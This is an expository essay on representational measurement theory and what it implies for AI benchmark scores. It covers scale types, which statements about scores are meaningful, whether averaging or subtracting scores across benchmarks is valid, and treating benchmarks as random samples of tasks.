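# When averaging or comparing AI evaluation scores is mathematically meaningful

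## Scale types, admissible transformations and meaningful statements

Representational measurement theory, a branch of the philosophy and mathematics of science, studies how numbers represent properties such as length, warmth or hardness, and what people may conclude from arithmetic on those numbers. Psychologists, philosophers and mathematicians gave it its present form between the 1940s and the 1970s, mostly with psychology and physics in mind. AI developers now rely on the same arithmetic when they score models on benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with a rule for marking the answers), average the scores, subtract one from another, and rank the models by the result on a leaderboard.

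Here is an invented leaderboard with two models and two benchmarks. The first benchmark is an exam, scored by the percentage of questions the model gets right. The second is scored by the length of the longest software task the model can finish, measured by the time a skilled programmer would need. Higher scores are better on both.

| Model | Exam (% correct) | Longest task (minutes) | Average using minutes | Longest task (hours) | Average using hours |
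|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 120 | 100 | 2 | 41 |
| B | 60 | 150 | 105 | 2.5 | 31.25 |

Model B has the higher average when task lengths are in minutes, but Model A leads by a wide margin when the same lengths are converted to hours. The ranking therefore depends on the choice of unit as well as on the models, and a reader who sees only the average cannot separate the two. To interpret scores, we need to know which conclusions hold in any unit and which depend on the unit chosen.

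Many tables of evaluation scores mix units, so it is easy to average minutes with percentages by accident. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026), which presents a method for predicting a new model's scores on benchmarks it has not yet taken, works mostly with percentages. A few of its columns use other scales, such as ratings from the programming-contest site Codeforces and Elo scores, which come from head-to-head comparisons as in chess. The paper also tries transforming the percentages before further calculation, using logarithms, square roots and ranks, among others. Each transformation keeps the models in the same order on a benchmark but changes the relative sizes of the gaps between them, so it alters the scores more than a change of unit would.

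Some benchmark designers already avoid this problem. *Quo Vadis, Visual In-Context Learning?* (2026) compares image models on tasks whose metrics have quite different ranges, and it averages the models' ranks on each metric instead of their raw scores. Using ranks removes the units but also discards how far apart the models were.

### Rods and length

Length is the standard example of measurement. Given a set of straight rods and no ruler, we can lay two side by side to see which sticks out further, or lay two end to end to make a longer one. The rods, the relation "at least as long as" and the operation of joining end to end form an *empirical relational system*, which is a set of objects and the relations we can observe among them before assigning any numbers.

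To measure the rods is to find a function φ that gives each rod a number in such a way that the numbers behave as the rods do:

- rod *a* is at least as long as rod *b* exactly when φ(*a*) ≥ φ(*b*);
- the number for *a* and *b* joined end to end is φ(*a*) + φ(*b*).

Mathematicians call a structure-preserving map of this kind a *homomorphism*. (An isomorphism would also have to give different rods different numbers, which is too strict, since two rods can be equally long.)

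A *representation theorem* proves that such a function exists, provided the observations obey certain conditions. For rods, one condition is that if *a* is longer than *b* and *b* is longer than *c*, then *a* is longer than *c*. Another is that joining the same extra rod to both *a* and *b* never changes which is longer. A third is that enough copies of any rod, laid end to end, will be longer than any other rod. These are claims about rods that could have been false, however obvious they seem, and without them we couldn't reliably measure a big rod by counting how many copies of a small one match it.

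A *uniqueness theorem* identifies which other functions would work as well as φ. For the rods, only positive multiples of φ, such as 2φ, would. Narens and Luce (1986) trace this approach to the physicist Helmholtz and to the mathematician Hölder, who published an improved version in 1901. Narens and Luce summarize that this kind of measurement is unique once a unit is chosen.

An *admissible transformation* of a scale is a rescaling that keeps all the information the scale carries. Multiplying lengths by 2.54 is admissible, but squaring them is not. For example, rods of length 3 and 4 join to make a rod of length 7, and the squares of these lengths are 9, 16 and 49. The longer rod still has the larger number, but 9 plus 16 is 25, not 49, so adding the numbers no longer matches joining the rods.

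If people could only compare rods side by side, and not join them, squaring the numbers would do no harm, because the numbers would record only order. The numbers could be the same whether or not the rods could be joined. Suppes and Zinnes (1963) conclude in *Basic Measurement Theory* that nobody can tell from the assigned numbers alone what kind of scale they form. One also has to know which observations the numbers represent, and which numerical relations represent those observations.

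The same point applies to AI with little adjustment. In *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence*, Perrier (2025) takes AI systems as the objects and uses the relation "is at least as capable as", which must correspond to ≥ among numbers. It is far from obvious that this relation meets the necessary conditions. One model may do better than another on some tasks and worse on others, and Perrier notes that it may then be impossible to place every system on a single line. Even when the systems can be ordered consistently, the relation establishes only their order.

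### The scale types

The usual classification of scales grew out of a dispute over whether human sensation can be measured. A committee of the British Association for the Advancement of Science studied the question for seven years, and its 19 members ended about as divided as they began. The psychologist S. S. Stevens, co-author of the loudness scale that the committee used as its test case, thought they were disagreeing about the meaning of "measurement". In *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, Stevens (1946) proposed asking instead which transformations of a scale's numbers leave it fit for its purpose. His answer gives four types of scale, which can be built up by adding one kind of observation at a time.

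A scale is *nominal* when we can establish only whether two things belong to the same class. Any labels will do as long as different classes get different ones, so every one-to-one renumbering is admissible. The numbers on football players are an example.

Some scales record only order. Mineralogists rank hardness by seeing which mineral scratches which. On the Mohs scale, diamond is 10 and corundum is 9, but 100 and 9 would record the scratch tests equally well. Any strictly increasing function is an admissible transformation of these numbers, so the scale is *ordinal*.

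An *interval* scale represents equal gaps as well as order. Stevens's example is the thermometer, whose makers mark off equal steps of temperature by equal expansions of a fluid. A renumbering must preserve order and keep equal gaps equal throughout the scale, so it must have the form *x* → *ax* + *b* with *a* > 0. The constant *b* moves the zero, and *a* sets the size of the degree.

When a quantity has a natural zero, such as no length or no mass, *b* must be 0 and the scale is a *ratio* scale. Counting also fixes *a* at 1, because there is no unit to choose when one counts the people in a room. The only admissible transformation is then the identity, which changes nothing. Stevens classified counting as a ratio scale, while Suppes and Zinnes classified it separately as an *absolute* scale.

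| Scale type | Admissible transformations | What the numbers record | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | any one-to-one renumbering | same or different | numbers on football players |
| Ordinal | any strictly increasing function | order | hardness of minerals |
| Interval | *x* → *ax* + *b*, with *a* > 0 | order and ratios of differences | temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit |
| Ratio | *x* → *ax*, with *a* > 0 | all of that, plus ratios | length, mass |
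| Absolute | *x* → *x* only | the number itself | people in a room |

Each class of transformations in the table contains the one below it. A statement that holds up under all the renumberings of an ordinal scale will therefore hold up on an interval or ratio scale too, and the reverse often fails. (Suppes and Zinnes also let an ordinal scale run backwards, so that a larger number means less. Most writers, Stevens included, admit only increasing functions.)

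Stevens offers a practical way to tell the types apart: change the numbers and check whether any information is lost. If adding a constant to every value loses nothing, the scale is not a ratio scale. If squaring or cubing the values also loses nothing, it is not an interval scale either. If any two values can be swapped without loss, it is not even ordinal.

The type of a scale can also change as knowledge grows. Temperature in Celsius is on an interval scale, because its zero point is a convention. The discovery of an absolute zero gave physicists the Kelvin scale, which has its zero there, so ratios of temperatures in kelvins make sense.

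Stevens listed the statistics that each type of scale in his classification permits, and people have argued over that list ever since. The theory itself became much more exact. Rizza (2025), in *Measurement theory in the context of scientific enquiry*, describes the chapter by Suppes and Zinnes as the first comprehensive survey of the programme that led to *Foundations of Measurement* by Krantz, Luce, Suppes and Tversky (first volume 1971). Rizza also warns against treating measurement with rods as the whole subject. Later work includes methods that do not fit the simple picture of one homomorphism into the numbers, such as conjoint measurement, which scales several factors at once from their joint effect.

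### Meaningful statements

Scale types matter because they determine which numerical statements are *meaningful*. Suppes and Zinnes count a statement as meaningful when no admissible transformation of its numbers can change its truth value.

One of their examples is the sentence that the novelist Stendhal weighed 150 on 2 September 1839. If this is true in pounds, it is false in kilograms, so the sentence has no definite meaning without a unit. The claim that Stendhal weighed 1.42 times as much as Jane Austen needs no unit, because changing the unit multiplies both weights by the same number and leaves their ratio unchanged.

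A meaningful statement need not be true or useful. In *Towards Meaningful Statements in IR Evaluation*, a paper on how researchers score search engines, Ferrante, Ferro and Fuhr (2021) give the example "A mouse weighs more than an elephant", which is meaningful because it is false in every unit of weight. Suppes and Zinnes concede in a footnote that their condition may be necessary but not sufficient. Meeting that condition shows only that a statement's truth or falsity does not depend on an arbitrary choice of numbers.

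Temperature is a familiar example for applying the definition. Celsius converts to Fahrenheit by *F* = 1.8*C* + 32.

The statement "Today's maximum temperature is 1.10 times yesterday's" is not meaningful, because its truth depends on whether temperature is measured in Fahrenheit or Celsius. Suppes and Zinnes give the example of a day at 110 °F after a day at 100 °F, a ratio of exactly 1.10. In Celsius, the same two days reach 43.3 and 37.8 degrees, a ratio of 1.15. The ratio changes because the conversion adds a constant *b*, and (*ax* + *b*)/(*ay* + *b*) is not in general equal to *x*/*y*.

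Adding "in Fahrenheit" to the sentence makes it definitely true or false. But Suppes and Zinnes point out that it then states an odd sort of fact, about the weather relative to an arbitrary choice of units. The choice is arbitrary because no meteorological experiment could show whether Fahrenheit or Celsius is the right scale. Naming the unit fixes the leaderboard claim in the same way. "B has the higher average when task length is in minutes" is true, but it is hard to see why that would matter.

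Ratios of differences do better. Let the maximum be 60 °F yesterday, 79 °F today and 99 °F tomorrow. The first rise is 19 degrees and the second is 20, so the first is 0.95 times the second. In Celsius both rises shrink to five ninths of their size, and the ratio is still 0.95. In symbols,

[(*ax* + *b*) − (*ay* + *b*)] / [(*az* + *b*) − (*aw* + *b*)] = (*x* − *y*)/(*z* − *w*).

Subtraction gets rid of *b*, and division then gets rid of *a*.

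Comparisons of arithmetic means hold too. Ferrante and colleagues use five temperatures for Paris (2, 2, 4, 8 and 36 °C) and five for Rome (1, 2, 4, 15 and 34 °C). Paris has the lower mean, 10.4 against 11.2. In Fahrenheit the means are 50.72 and 52.16, so Paris is still lower. The order always stays the same because converting every reading and then averaging gives the same result as converting the mean, and the conversion is an increasing function.

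Whether a comparison of averages is meaningful depends on the type of average and the scale. The geometric mean, which multiplies the five readings and takes the fifth root, puts Paris above Rome in Celsius (5.40 against 5.27) but below it in Fahrenheit (46.74 against 48.17). Comparing arithmetic means is safe here only because temperature is on an interval scale. If the readings conveyed only order, cubing every Celsius reading would be admissible, and this would reverse the ranking, giving Paris a mean of about 9,450 and Rome about 8,550.

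Suppes and Zinnes conclude that whether an operation is permissible on a scale depends on the whole statement in which it occurs. For example, "The maxima on Monday and Tuesday add up to more than the maximum on Wednesday" is meaningless on an interval scale, because shifting the zero adds *b* twice on the left and once on the right, and a large enough shift can reverse the inequality. Comparing the means of two cities also involves addition, but the shift adds exactly one *b* to each side, even if the cities have different numbers of readings, so the inequality still holds.

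### Shared and independent scales

The Paris and Rome example assumed that anyone who converted the Paris readings to Fahrenheit would also convert the Rome readings, so the same transformation applied to all ten numbers. When all the scores in a calculation have to change together like this, they lie on a *shared scale*.

Height and weight, by contrast, lie on *independent scales*, where each set of scores may be transformed separately. A doctor who switches from centimetres to inches does not need to convert the weights.

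Marichal and Mesiar (2009), in *Meaningful aggregation functions mapping ordinal scales into an ordinal scale*, write the difference as a pair of equations. Let *F* be a rule that combines the scores *x*₁, …, *x*ₙ into one number, such as an average. On a shared scale, *F* is acceptable if for every admissible φ there is an admissible ψ with

*F*(φ(*x*₁), …, φ(*x*ₙ)) = ψ(*F*(*x*₁, …, *x*ₙ)).

On independent scales the requirement is

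*F*(φ₁(*x*₁), …, φₙ(*x*ₙ)) = ψ(*F*(*x*₁, …, *x*ₙ)),

for every choice of φ₁, …, φₙ. In words, rescaling the inputs may do no more to the combined score than rescale it, and in the same way for every set of inputs. The second condition is much harder to meet, because it has to hold for every combination of separate rescalings, and the shared rescalings are just the special case in which all of them happen to coincide. For a leaderboard, the part that matters is the order of the models. *Aggregation functions for decision making* (2009) puts the test for that case plainly: a ranking method is meaningful if the ranking does not depend on scale transformations.

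The invented leaderboard can now be taken apart. Write *a*₁ for the unit of the exam column and *a*₂ for the unit of the task column, with both equal to 1 for percentages and minutes. Model A leads by 20 on the exam and trails by 30 minutes on the tasks, so its total exceeds B's by

20*a*₁ − 30*a*₂.

In minutes this is −10, and B wins. In hours *a*₂ is 1/60, the difference is 19.5, and A wins. If the two columns shared a scale, *a*₁ and *a*₂ would be equal, the difference would be −10 times a positive number, and B would win in every unit. Because the units are independent and each model leads in one column, the sign of the difference depends on the ratio of *a*₁ to *a*₂. The scores don't determine that ratio, so whoever chooses the units also decides which model wins, probably without noticing.

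The same reasoning explains why science pupils learn that it makes no sense to add a height to a weight, yet later learn to multiply a velocity by a time, a puzzle with which Suppes and Zinnes open their chapter. When *x* and *y* are measured on independent ratio scales, changing the units turns the product *xy* into *a*₁*a*₂*xy*. Every product is multiplied by the same positive constant, so comparisons between products still hold. The sum becomes *a*₁*x* + *a*₂*y*, which is generally not a constant multiple of *x* + *y*, so comparisons between sums can change.

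Two sets of scores share a scale only if the way they were produced means that transforming one requires transforming the other in the same way. Having the same range of values is not enough. Air temperature in Celsius and relative humidity in per cent can both run from 0 to 100, but converting the temperature to Fahrenheit leaves the humidity unchanged. Similarly, two benchmarks that both report percentages may or may not share a scale.

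## What kind of scale an AI evaluation score lies on

Whether two benchmark percentages share a scale depends on what they measure, which the percentages alone don't determine. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that correctly answers 15 of 20 problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. One person could read the 75% as a report on those 20 problems, and another as a sign of how well the model reasons mathematically. The paper calls something directly observable, such as accuracy on a named set of questions, a *criterion*, and an abstract quality, such as mathematical reasoning, a *construct*. It uses the distinction to work out how much evidence a claim needs, but the distinction also determines the scale type, and so which arithmetic is meaningful.

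### Two readings of one percentage

Accuracy, the proportion of a fixed set of questions that a model solved, is on an absolute scale because it comes from counting. If Model A solves 80 of 100 questions and Model B solves 40, then A solved 40 more than B, and twice as many. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, an essay on why charts of AI progress lack a trustworthy vertical axis, calls benchmark scores ratio scales in themselves. A ratio scale is enough to support "twice as many", which stays true in any unit. "40 more" needs an absolute scale, because changing the unit on a ratio scale would change the 40.

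Both statements are about those 100 questions. They don't say how either model would do on the next one.

The same scores can also be read as measures of mathematical ability. Stevens's test is to change the numbers and see what information is lost. Squaring 0.80 and 0.40 gives 0.64 and 0.16, which are wrong as proportions of questions solved but show which model is better at mathematics just as well as the originals do. Squaring changes the ratio between the scores from two to four, and the test results give no reason to prefer "twice as good" to "four times as good", so neither statement is meaningful when the scores are read as measures of ability.

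Two models can also tie on the proportion of questions solved but differ in estimated ability. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) reports two models with the same accuracy, 0.833, on WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning. A statistical model that accounts for the difficulty of each question gives one an ability of 1.2 and the other 0.6, because the first did better on the harder questions.

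### How the choice of questions stretches the scale

When scores are read as measures of ability, the size of the gap between two models' scores doesn't show how far apart their abilities are, because whoever writes the test decides how many questions to include at each level of difficulty. As an invented example, suppose mathematics questions fall into four bands of difficulty: easy, medium, hard and very hard. Model X solves only the easy questions, Model Y solves the easy and medium ones, and Model Z solves all but the very hard ones. Three people each write a test of 100 questions.

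| Test | Easy | Medium | Hard | Very hard | X scores | Y scores | Z scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 30 | 20 | 20 | 30 | 30 | 50 | 70 |
| Q | 12 | 8 | 60 | 20 | 12 | 20 | 80 |
| R | 20 | 60 | 8 | 12 | 20 | 80 | 88 |

Tests P, Q and R all rank model Z above Y and Y above X, but the relative sizes of the gaps differ. On Test P, the two gaps are equal. On Test Q, the gap between Y and Z is 7.5 times the gap between X and Y. On Test R, the gap between X and Y is 7.5 times the gap between Y and Z.

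Let θ be a model's ability and *F*(θ) its score, the share of the test's questions that a model of that ability can solve. *F* never falls as θ rises, but its shape depends entirely on how the test-writer spread the questions over the levels of difficulty. Where *F* is flat, models of different ability get the same score because no question's difficulty falls between their abilities, so the score doesn't even rank them. This often happens near 0% and 100%.

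Test P has as many medium questions as hard ones, but that doesn't necessarily make it fair. The gaps are equal only if the medium and hard bands are equally wide, and we can't tell from the example whether they are. Psychologists call a set of questions with this strict order a *Guttman scale*. As Lewis points out, a model that passes the ten easiest questions on such a scale is better than one that passes nine, but the data contain no distances between the questions.

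Lizka Vaintrob (2026), in *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem*, describes a benchmark as a warped projection of the capability we care about. In some regions a small gain in capability raises the score a lot, and in others a large gain barely changes it. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) puts models and benchmarks on a common capability scale and uses a slope parameter to represent how sharply a benchmark's score changes with capability. The slope depends on how widely the benchmark's tasks vary in difficulty.

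Vaintrob uses the example of FrontierMath, whose three original tiers contain 300 hard mathematics problems. A model that scores 50% has solved half of them, but that does not put us halfway to automating mathematics. A model at 30% is also not three fifths of the way to one at 50%. A 20-point gain means 60 more solved problems, and Vaintrob sees at least two possible causes. A new training method might have improved the model's mathematics broadly, or the model might have learned one skill that 60 similar problems all required. These causes can't be told apart from the score alone, so someone has to look at the problems.

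Even the ranking of models is less certain than in the invented example, where every model progressed through the problems in the same order. FrontierMath later added a fourth, harder tier. In December 2025, Vaintrob noticed that one Gemini 3 model solved about 20% of that tier and about 40% of the first three, while another solved about 5% of the fourth tier and 60% of the first three. Which model is better at mathematics depends on how much the hardest problems should count.

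Question-writers' difficulty labels don't establish what kind of scale the scores lie on either. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tested 22 language models on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. NIST's *New Report* (2026) found that how difficult a question was for the models was only weakly related to the difficulty its writer had assigned. Without further evidence, a score read as a measure of ability can therefore be treated as ordinal at most, and sometimes not even as ordinal.

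One proposed remedy, discussed in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026), is to anchor scores to familiar levels of human performance, much as Celsius anchored temperature to the freezing and boiling points of water. These reference points fix a zero and a unit, but they don't make the steps in between equal. A commenter on Lewis's essay draws a parallel with thermometers. One based on an ideal gas and one based on electrical conductivity can each look linear, yet agree only at the two temperatures used to calibrate them. Physicists needed a theory of heat to choose between such scales, and AI evaluators have no comparable theory of ability.

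### From the score to what one cares about

Lewis splits the route from a score to a conclusion into two steps:

measurement → measurand → what one cares about.

The *measurand* is what the test directly measures, such as skill at answering questions of a certain kind. How well the score reflects the measurand depends on the test's reliability. Psychologists use the term *construct validity* for how well the measurand represents mathematical ability in general.

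Suppose for a moment that there is no noise. Let *c* be the quantity we care about, *m* = *g*(*c*) the measurand and *s* = *f*(*m*) the score. If *f* and *g* are both strictly increasing, then so is *f*(*g*(*c*)), and the order of the scores matches the order of *c* however bent the two curves are. To compare gaps we need much more, namely *f*(*g*(*c*)) = *ac* + *b* with *a* above 0. To compare ratios we also need *b* = 0. (Vaintrob asks for scores proportional to the thing measured, which is the condition for ratios. A straight line that misses zero is good enough for comparing gaps.)

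Real tests are noisy, but Lewis argues that their scores still preserve order, in the sense that the higher scorer is probably better, as long as the correlations are positive. Weaker correlations only make this less likely.

This is right only if the errors in the two steps are unrelated. They might not be: a developer who drills a model on the format of a test could raise its score while making it worse at everything else. Where the errors are unrelated and all the quantities follow bell curves, the chance that the higher scorer of a randomly chosen pair is truly better is

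1/2 + arcsin(*r*₁*r*₂)/π,

where *r*₁ and *r*₂ are the correlations for the two steps. If both are 0.9, the chance is about 80%. If both are 0.6, it is about 62%, which is not a great improvement on tossing a coin. Order survives loose links, but only as a tendency, and it is least reliable for models with nearly equal scores.

Two sets of scores can be highly correlated even when the relative sizes of their gaps differ greatly. The whole numbers from 1 to 10 have a correlation of 0.97 with their own squares, which most evaluators would consider high for a benchmark. Yet squaring turns the step from 1 to 2 into a step of 3, and the step from 9 to 10 into a step of 19.

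In sprinting, both steps work well. Someone who runs 100 metres in 20 seconds is about half as fast as a professional sprinter, because a sprint time is very nearly what we mean by speed. Lewis contrasts this with football. A stopwatch measures a footballer's running speed just as well, but a player who runs 10% faster is not 10% better at football. For qualities such as agility or vision, even the measurement is uncertain, because nobody knows whether equal differences in score on a test of ball skills are equal differences in skill.

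The shape of the link also depends on what the ability is used for. Lewis suggests that for an autopilot, the last fraction of a per cent may be all that counts, since anything less reliable is useless. For scientific breakthroughs, any success rate above zero might be transformative, and later improvements would be a bonus. The same ten-point gain could therefore matter a lot on one benchmark and little on another, even if both started from the same score.

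We could try to avoid the problem by definition. Perrier mentions the *operationalist* view, on which a capability is just the procedure for measuring it. If "mathematical ability" means only the proportion of FrontierMath solved, the score is on an absolute scale again and all the arithmetic is meaningful. But the term then no longer means what readers take it to mean. Lewis argues that some definitions are plainly bad, such as defining musicianship as how fast someone can play the notes.

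That answer also supports the other side, since it relies on our knowing something about ability beyond order. Lewis accepts this. Most people would agree that the gap in democracy between the United States and North Korea is larger than the gap between Iceland and the United States, so they can rank some differences as well as the countries themselves. Judgements like this rule out the more extreme increasing transformations. But they soon become too hard to make when the gaps are similar in size, and they never show that one gap is exactly twice another, which an interval scale would need.

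### What common metrics record

Vaintrob is more relaxed about metrics that directly estimate a real-world quantity than about percentage scores on a set of varied questions. Her examples include how much faster people work with AI help, how many steps ahead an agent can reliably plan, how much text a model can take in at once, the profits an agent makes, and time horizons, which measure capability by the length of task a model can complete. She also accepts scores whose units belong to the activity itself, even when the activity matters less. These include Elo ratings, the number of turns a model needs to learn to coordinate with copies of itself, and Brier scores, which average the squared errors of probability forecasts.

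Finally, she makes a cautious exception for unusually careful collections of tasks, such as GDPval. She understands GDPval as an attempt to sample knowledge work representatively, scored by how often AI output beats human output in blinded comparisons.

A natural unit establishes how a score relates to the quantity being measured, but not how that quantity relates to the model's ability. For example, halving a model's response time makes it twice as fast. As Lewis notes, a provider can do that by running the same model with more computing power, and few people would say that this makes the model cleverer.

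The table below applies the two readings to six common outputs. "As itself" means reading the output as a record of what happened in the test. "As ability" means reading it as a sign of how good the model is in general, with no further assumptions.

| Output | What it records | Admissible as itself | Admissible as ability | A statement it licenses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | share of a fixed set of items solved | identity only | any strictly increasing function, at best | "A solved 20 more of these 100 items than B." |
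| Rubric or judge rating | which answers the judge put in a higher category | any strictly increasing function | the same, if the judge is consistent | "The judge rated A's answer above B's." |
| Pairwise win rate | share of comparisons won against a named opponent | identity only | any strictly increasing function, for a fixed opponent and prompts | "Raters preferred A to B in 60 of 100 comparisons." |
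| Log loss | how improbable the model found the actual text, on a log scale | *x* → *ax*, with *a* > 0 | any strictly increasing function, at best | "A's loss on this text is 10% lower than B's." |
| Completion time | how long a run took | *x* → *ax*, with *a* > 0 | any strictly increasing function, if hardware and success are equal | "A finished this task in half the time B took." |
| Cost | how much money a run used | *x* → *ax*, with *a* > 0 | any strictly increasing function, if prices and success are equal | "This run cost three times as much with A as with B." |

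The top row covers most current practice. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks and found that 81.3% scored at least some answers by exact match with a correct answer. Another language model judged answers in 17.1% of the benchmarks, and people rated them in 13.0%.

Ratings are the only output here that may be merely ordinal even as a record of the test. A judge who gives a 4 has chosen a category, and numbering the categories 1, 2, 3, 10 and 50 instead of 1 to 5 would record that choice equally well. Counts of how often the judge chose each category are again on an absolute scale, but they measure frequency, not quality.

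Log loss shows why the exact quantity needs to be named. Its unit depends on the base of the logarithm. Base 2 gives bits and the natural logarithm gives nats, so converting between them multiplies every loss by the same constant. Researchers also report *perplexity*, which is 2 raised to the power of the loss in bits. When the loss falls from 3 bits to 2, it drops by a third, while perplexity drops by half, from 8 to 4. Both figures are correct, but neither measures how much the model's command of language improved.

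Perrier has a table of scale types for AI too, with one kind of example for each type. Classifying models by architecture is nominal, and ranking them on a leaderboard is ordinal. A hypothetical capability score from a statistical model with an arbitrary zero is interval, while training time, energy use and parameter count are ratio. The two tables agree about time. They differ in that Perrier's attaches a scale type to each example, and so has no obvious place for accuracy, which changes type with the reading. A leaderboard rank is ordinal, but the accuracy used to compute it is absolute as a count. (Parameter count is a count as well, so it too is absolute in the sense used here.)

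Perrier does have a proposal that would take care of this. Everyone who states a measurement of AI would declare four things along with it:

- the empirical system;
- the numerical system that represents it;
- the mapping from one to the other;
- the *uniqueness group*, which is the set of admissible transformations.

A FrontierMath score can be declared to lie on either of two scales. In the first declaration, the empirical system consists of models and the problems each has solved, the mapping counts those problems and divides by 300, and the uniqueness group contains only the identity. In the second, the empirical relation is "at least as good at mathematics as", the mapping assigns the same percentages, and the uniqueness group contains every strictly increasing function. Differences between scores are meaningful only under the first declaration, but the published number is the same under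 both, so readers need to know which one applies before they subtract.

The benchmarking tool beam already requires something close to this. Whoever defines a metric must declare its scale type and explain the choice in a free-text field. Runtime in seconds, for instance, is declared as ratio. This should catch many mistakes, but the declaration applies to the metric rather than to the claims people make with it, so someone who enters accuracy under a single type still has to choose one reading. In safety testing, *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) checks whether benchmarks specify the real-world quantity behind their scores and whether differences between scores are interpretable. Attack success rates need the same treatment, since they are proportions of a particular set of attempts.

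A claim that scores lie on a stronger type of scale needs evidence, and researchers sometimes look for it. *Artificiality's First Exam* (2026) measures the ability of 12 language models to continue sequences, using other language models as reference machines to grade the difficulty of each item. If the resulting scale is a ratio scale, abilities measured with different reference machines should be proportional, like temperatures in kelvin and rankine, rather than linear with an offset, like temperatures in Celsius and Fahrenheit. Showing this requires both a high correlation between any two sets of abilities and a fitted line that passes through zero, because adding a constant to one set leaves the correlation unchanged.

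### Benchmarks as random samples

The argument so far treats a benchmark as a fixed list of questions that somebody chose. A good reply is that the questions can instead be a random sample from a defined population of tasks, in which case accuracy estimates the share of that population the model would solve. This success rate is a proportion, so it is on an absolute scale, and its differences and ratios are meaningful. The test-writer's choice of questions no longer stretches the scale, because the population fixes how many tasks there are at each level of difficulty.

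*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), the NIST document behind the GPQA-Diamond result, distinguishes *benchmark accuracy* from *generalized accuracy*. Benchmark accuracy is performance on the questions in the benchmark, and generalized accuracy is performance across the larger universe of similar questions. The two estimates may be similar, but the estimate of generalized accuracy is more uncertain because another sample would have contained other questions. NIST notes that some pairs of models differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

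In an invented example, two models each answer the same 300 questions once. A alone solves 45 of them, B alone solves 30, and they agree on the rest. A's lead of 15 questions, or 5 percentage points, is a fact about these two runs. As an estimate for the population of questions, it has a 95% margin of error of about 5.6 points either way, so B could well be the better model there.

*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) gives three conditions that are together sufficient for the reply to hold. The evaluation data must be independent of the models, which rules out training on the test questions. The data must be drawn independently from a single distribution. There must also be enough data for the sample average to come close to the average over the distribution. Weaker versions of these conditions can also suffice, but with drawbacks. For example, some dependence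 between models and test data is tolerable, but the error bounds may become much wider.

Few benchmarks can use this reply. In the review by Bean and colleagues, only 17.1% of benchmarks used any random sampling from a defined space of tasks, and only 7.0% used nothing else. Convenience sampling, which takes whatever data are readily available, was the sole method in 12.3% and part of the method in another 27.0%. In one of their examples, a benchmark that reuses questions from a no-calculator exam will contain numbers that the examiners chose to make the arithmetic easy, so its scores won't predict how well models handle larger numbers.

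Even careful resampling of the same population can give a different rate. Freiesleben and Zezulka describe how Recht and colleagues rebuilt the test set of ImageNet, a standard benchmark for classifying images, by following the original collection procedure. Models did about 11% to 14% worse on the new images, but their ranking stayed the same. Recht and colleagues attributed the drop to subtle differences in how the images were collected. Other replacements for ImageNet have also produced large drops and stable rankings. Freiesleben and Zezulka conclude that claims about rankings are better supported than claims about absolute error rates, which is what Lewis's argument would lead one to expect.

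Defining the population also means deciding what counts as one task. An office might have 90 jobs that take ten minutes each and 10 jobs that take ten hours each. A model that can do all the short jobs and none of the long ones has a success rate of 90% if we count jobs, but only 13% if we count hours of work. Both are valid success rates on absolute scales, and random sampling can estimate whichever one the sampler has defined, but it can't determine which is right.

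If an employer wants to know what share of next month's support tickets a model will resolve, the success rate on a random sample of similar tickets is very nearly the right measure. The population is next month's tickets, and each ticket counts once. This approach doesn't help someone who wants to know how good the model is at reasoning, because whoever defines the population of reasoning tasks decides how many of them are hard.

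## Averaging scores that share one scale

An average is easiest to defend when all its scores share one scale. If a single judge grades every answer from 1 to 5, for example, anyone who renumbers the grades must do so for every answer and every model. Even then, whether comparing the averages is meaningful depends on the type of scale.

### From interval scales to ordinal ones

Let model A have scores *x*₁, …, *x*ₙ with mean *x̄*, and let model B have scores *y*₁, …, *y*ₘ with mean *ȳ*. On a shared interval scale, an admissible transformation turns every score *s* into *as* + *b*, with *a* > 0. Then

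mean of (*axᵢ* + *b*) = *ax̄* + *b* and mean of (*ayⱼ* + *b*) = *aȳ* + *b*,

and *ax̄* + *b* > *aȳ* + *b* exactly when *x̄* > *ȳ*.

The comparison between Paris and Rome is an example of this. The transformation multiplies every gap between two means by *a*, so the ratio of two such gaps is also meaningful.

The first line of this proof fails for curved transformations. Marichal and Mesiar give an example with two pairs of ratings. The ratings 3 and 5 have a mean of 4, and the ratings 1 and 8 have a higher mean of 4.5. If the scale is ordinal, we may recode 1, 3, 5 and 8 as 1, 4, 7 and 8, which keeps them in order. The first pair becomes 4 and 7, with a mean of 5.5, which is now higher than the second pair's unchanged mean of 4.5.

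Some comparisons of means give the same result under every recoding that keeps the grades in order. Ratings of 3 and 5 always have a higher mean than ratings of 1 and 4, because 3 stays above 1 and 5 stays above 4. This is a simple case of *stochastic dominance*. In general, though, the mean is unreliable on an ordinal scale.

### Rules that survive every recoding

The minimum does better than the mean here. The lower rating in the first pair is 3 and in the second it is 1. After recoding they are 4 and 1, so the first pair is still ahead. Marichal and Mesiar describe all the rules that behave this way, given some conditions:

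- the ratings can take any value in an open interval, which has no fixed top or bottom;
- when all the ratings are equal, the combined score equals them too (*idempotency*);
- raising one rating never lowers the combined score, or else the combined score varies continuously with the ratings.

A rule that meets these conditions preserves comparisons under every shared increasing recoding if and only if it is built only from minimums and maximums. One such rule takes the lower of the first two ratings, then the higher of that and the third. If the rule must also ignore which judge or question each rating came from, it must be an *order statistic*, which picks the *k*th lowest rating for some fixed *k*. The minimum, the maximum and the median of an odd number of ratings are all order statistics. Marichal, in *Comparison meaningful aggregation functions*, credits an early version of this result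 to Orlov (1981).

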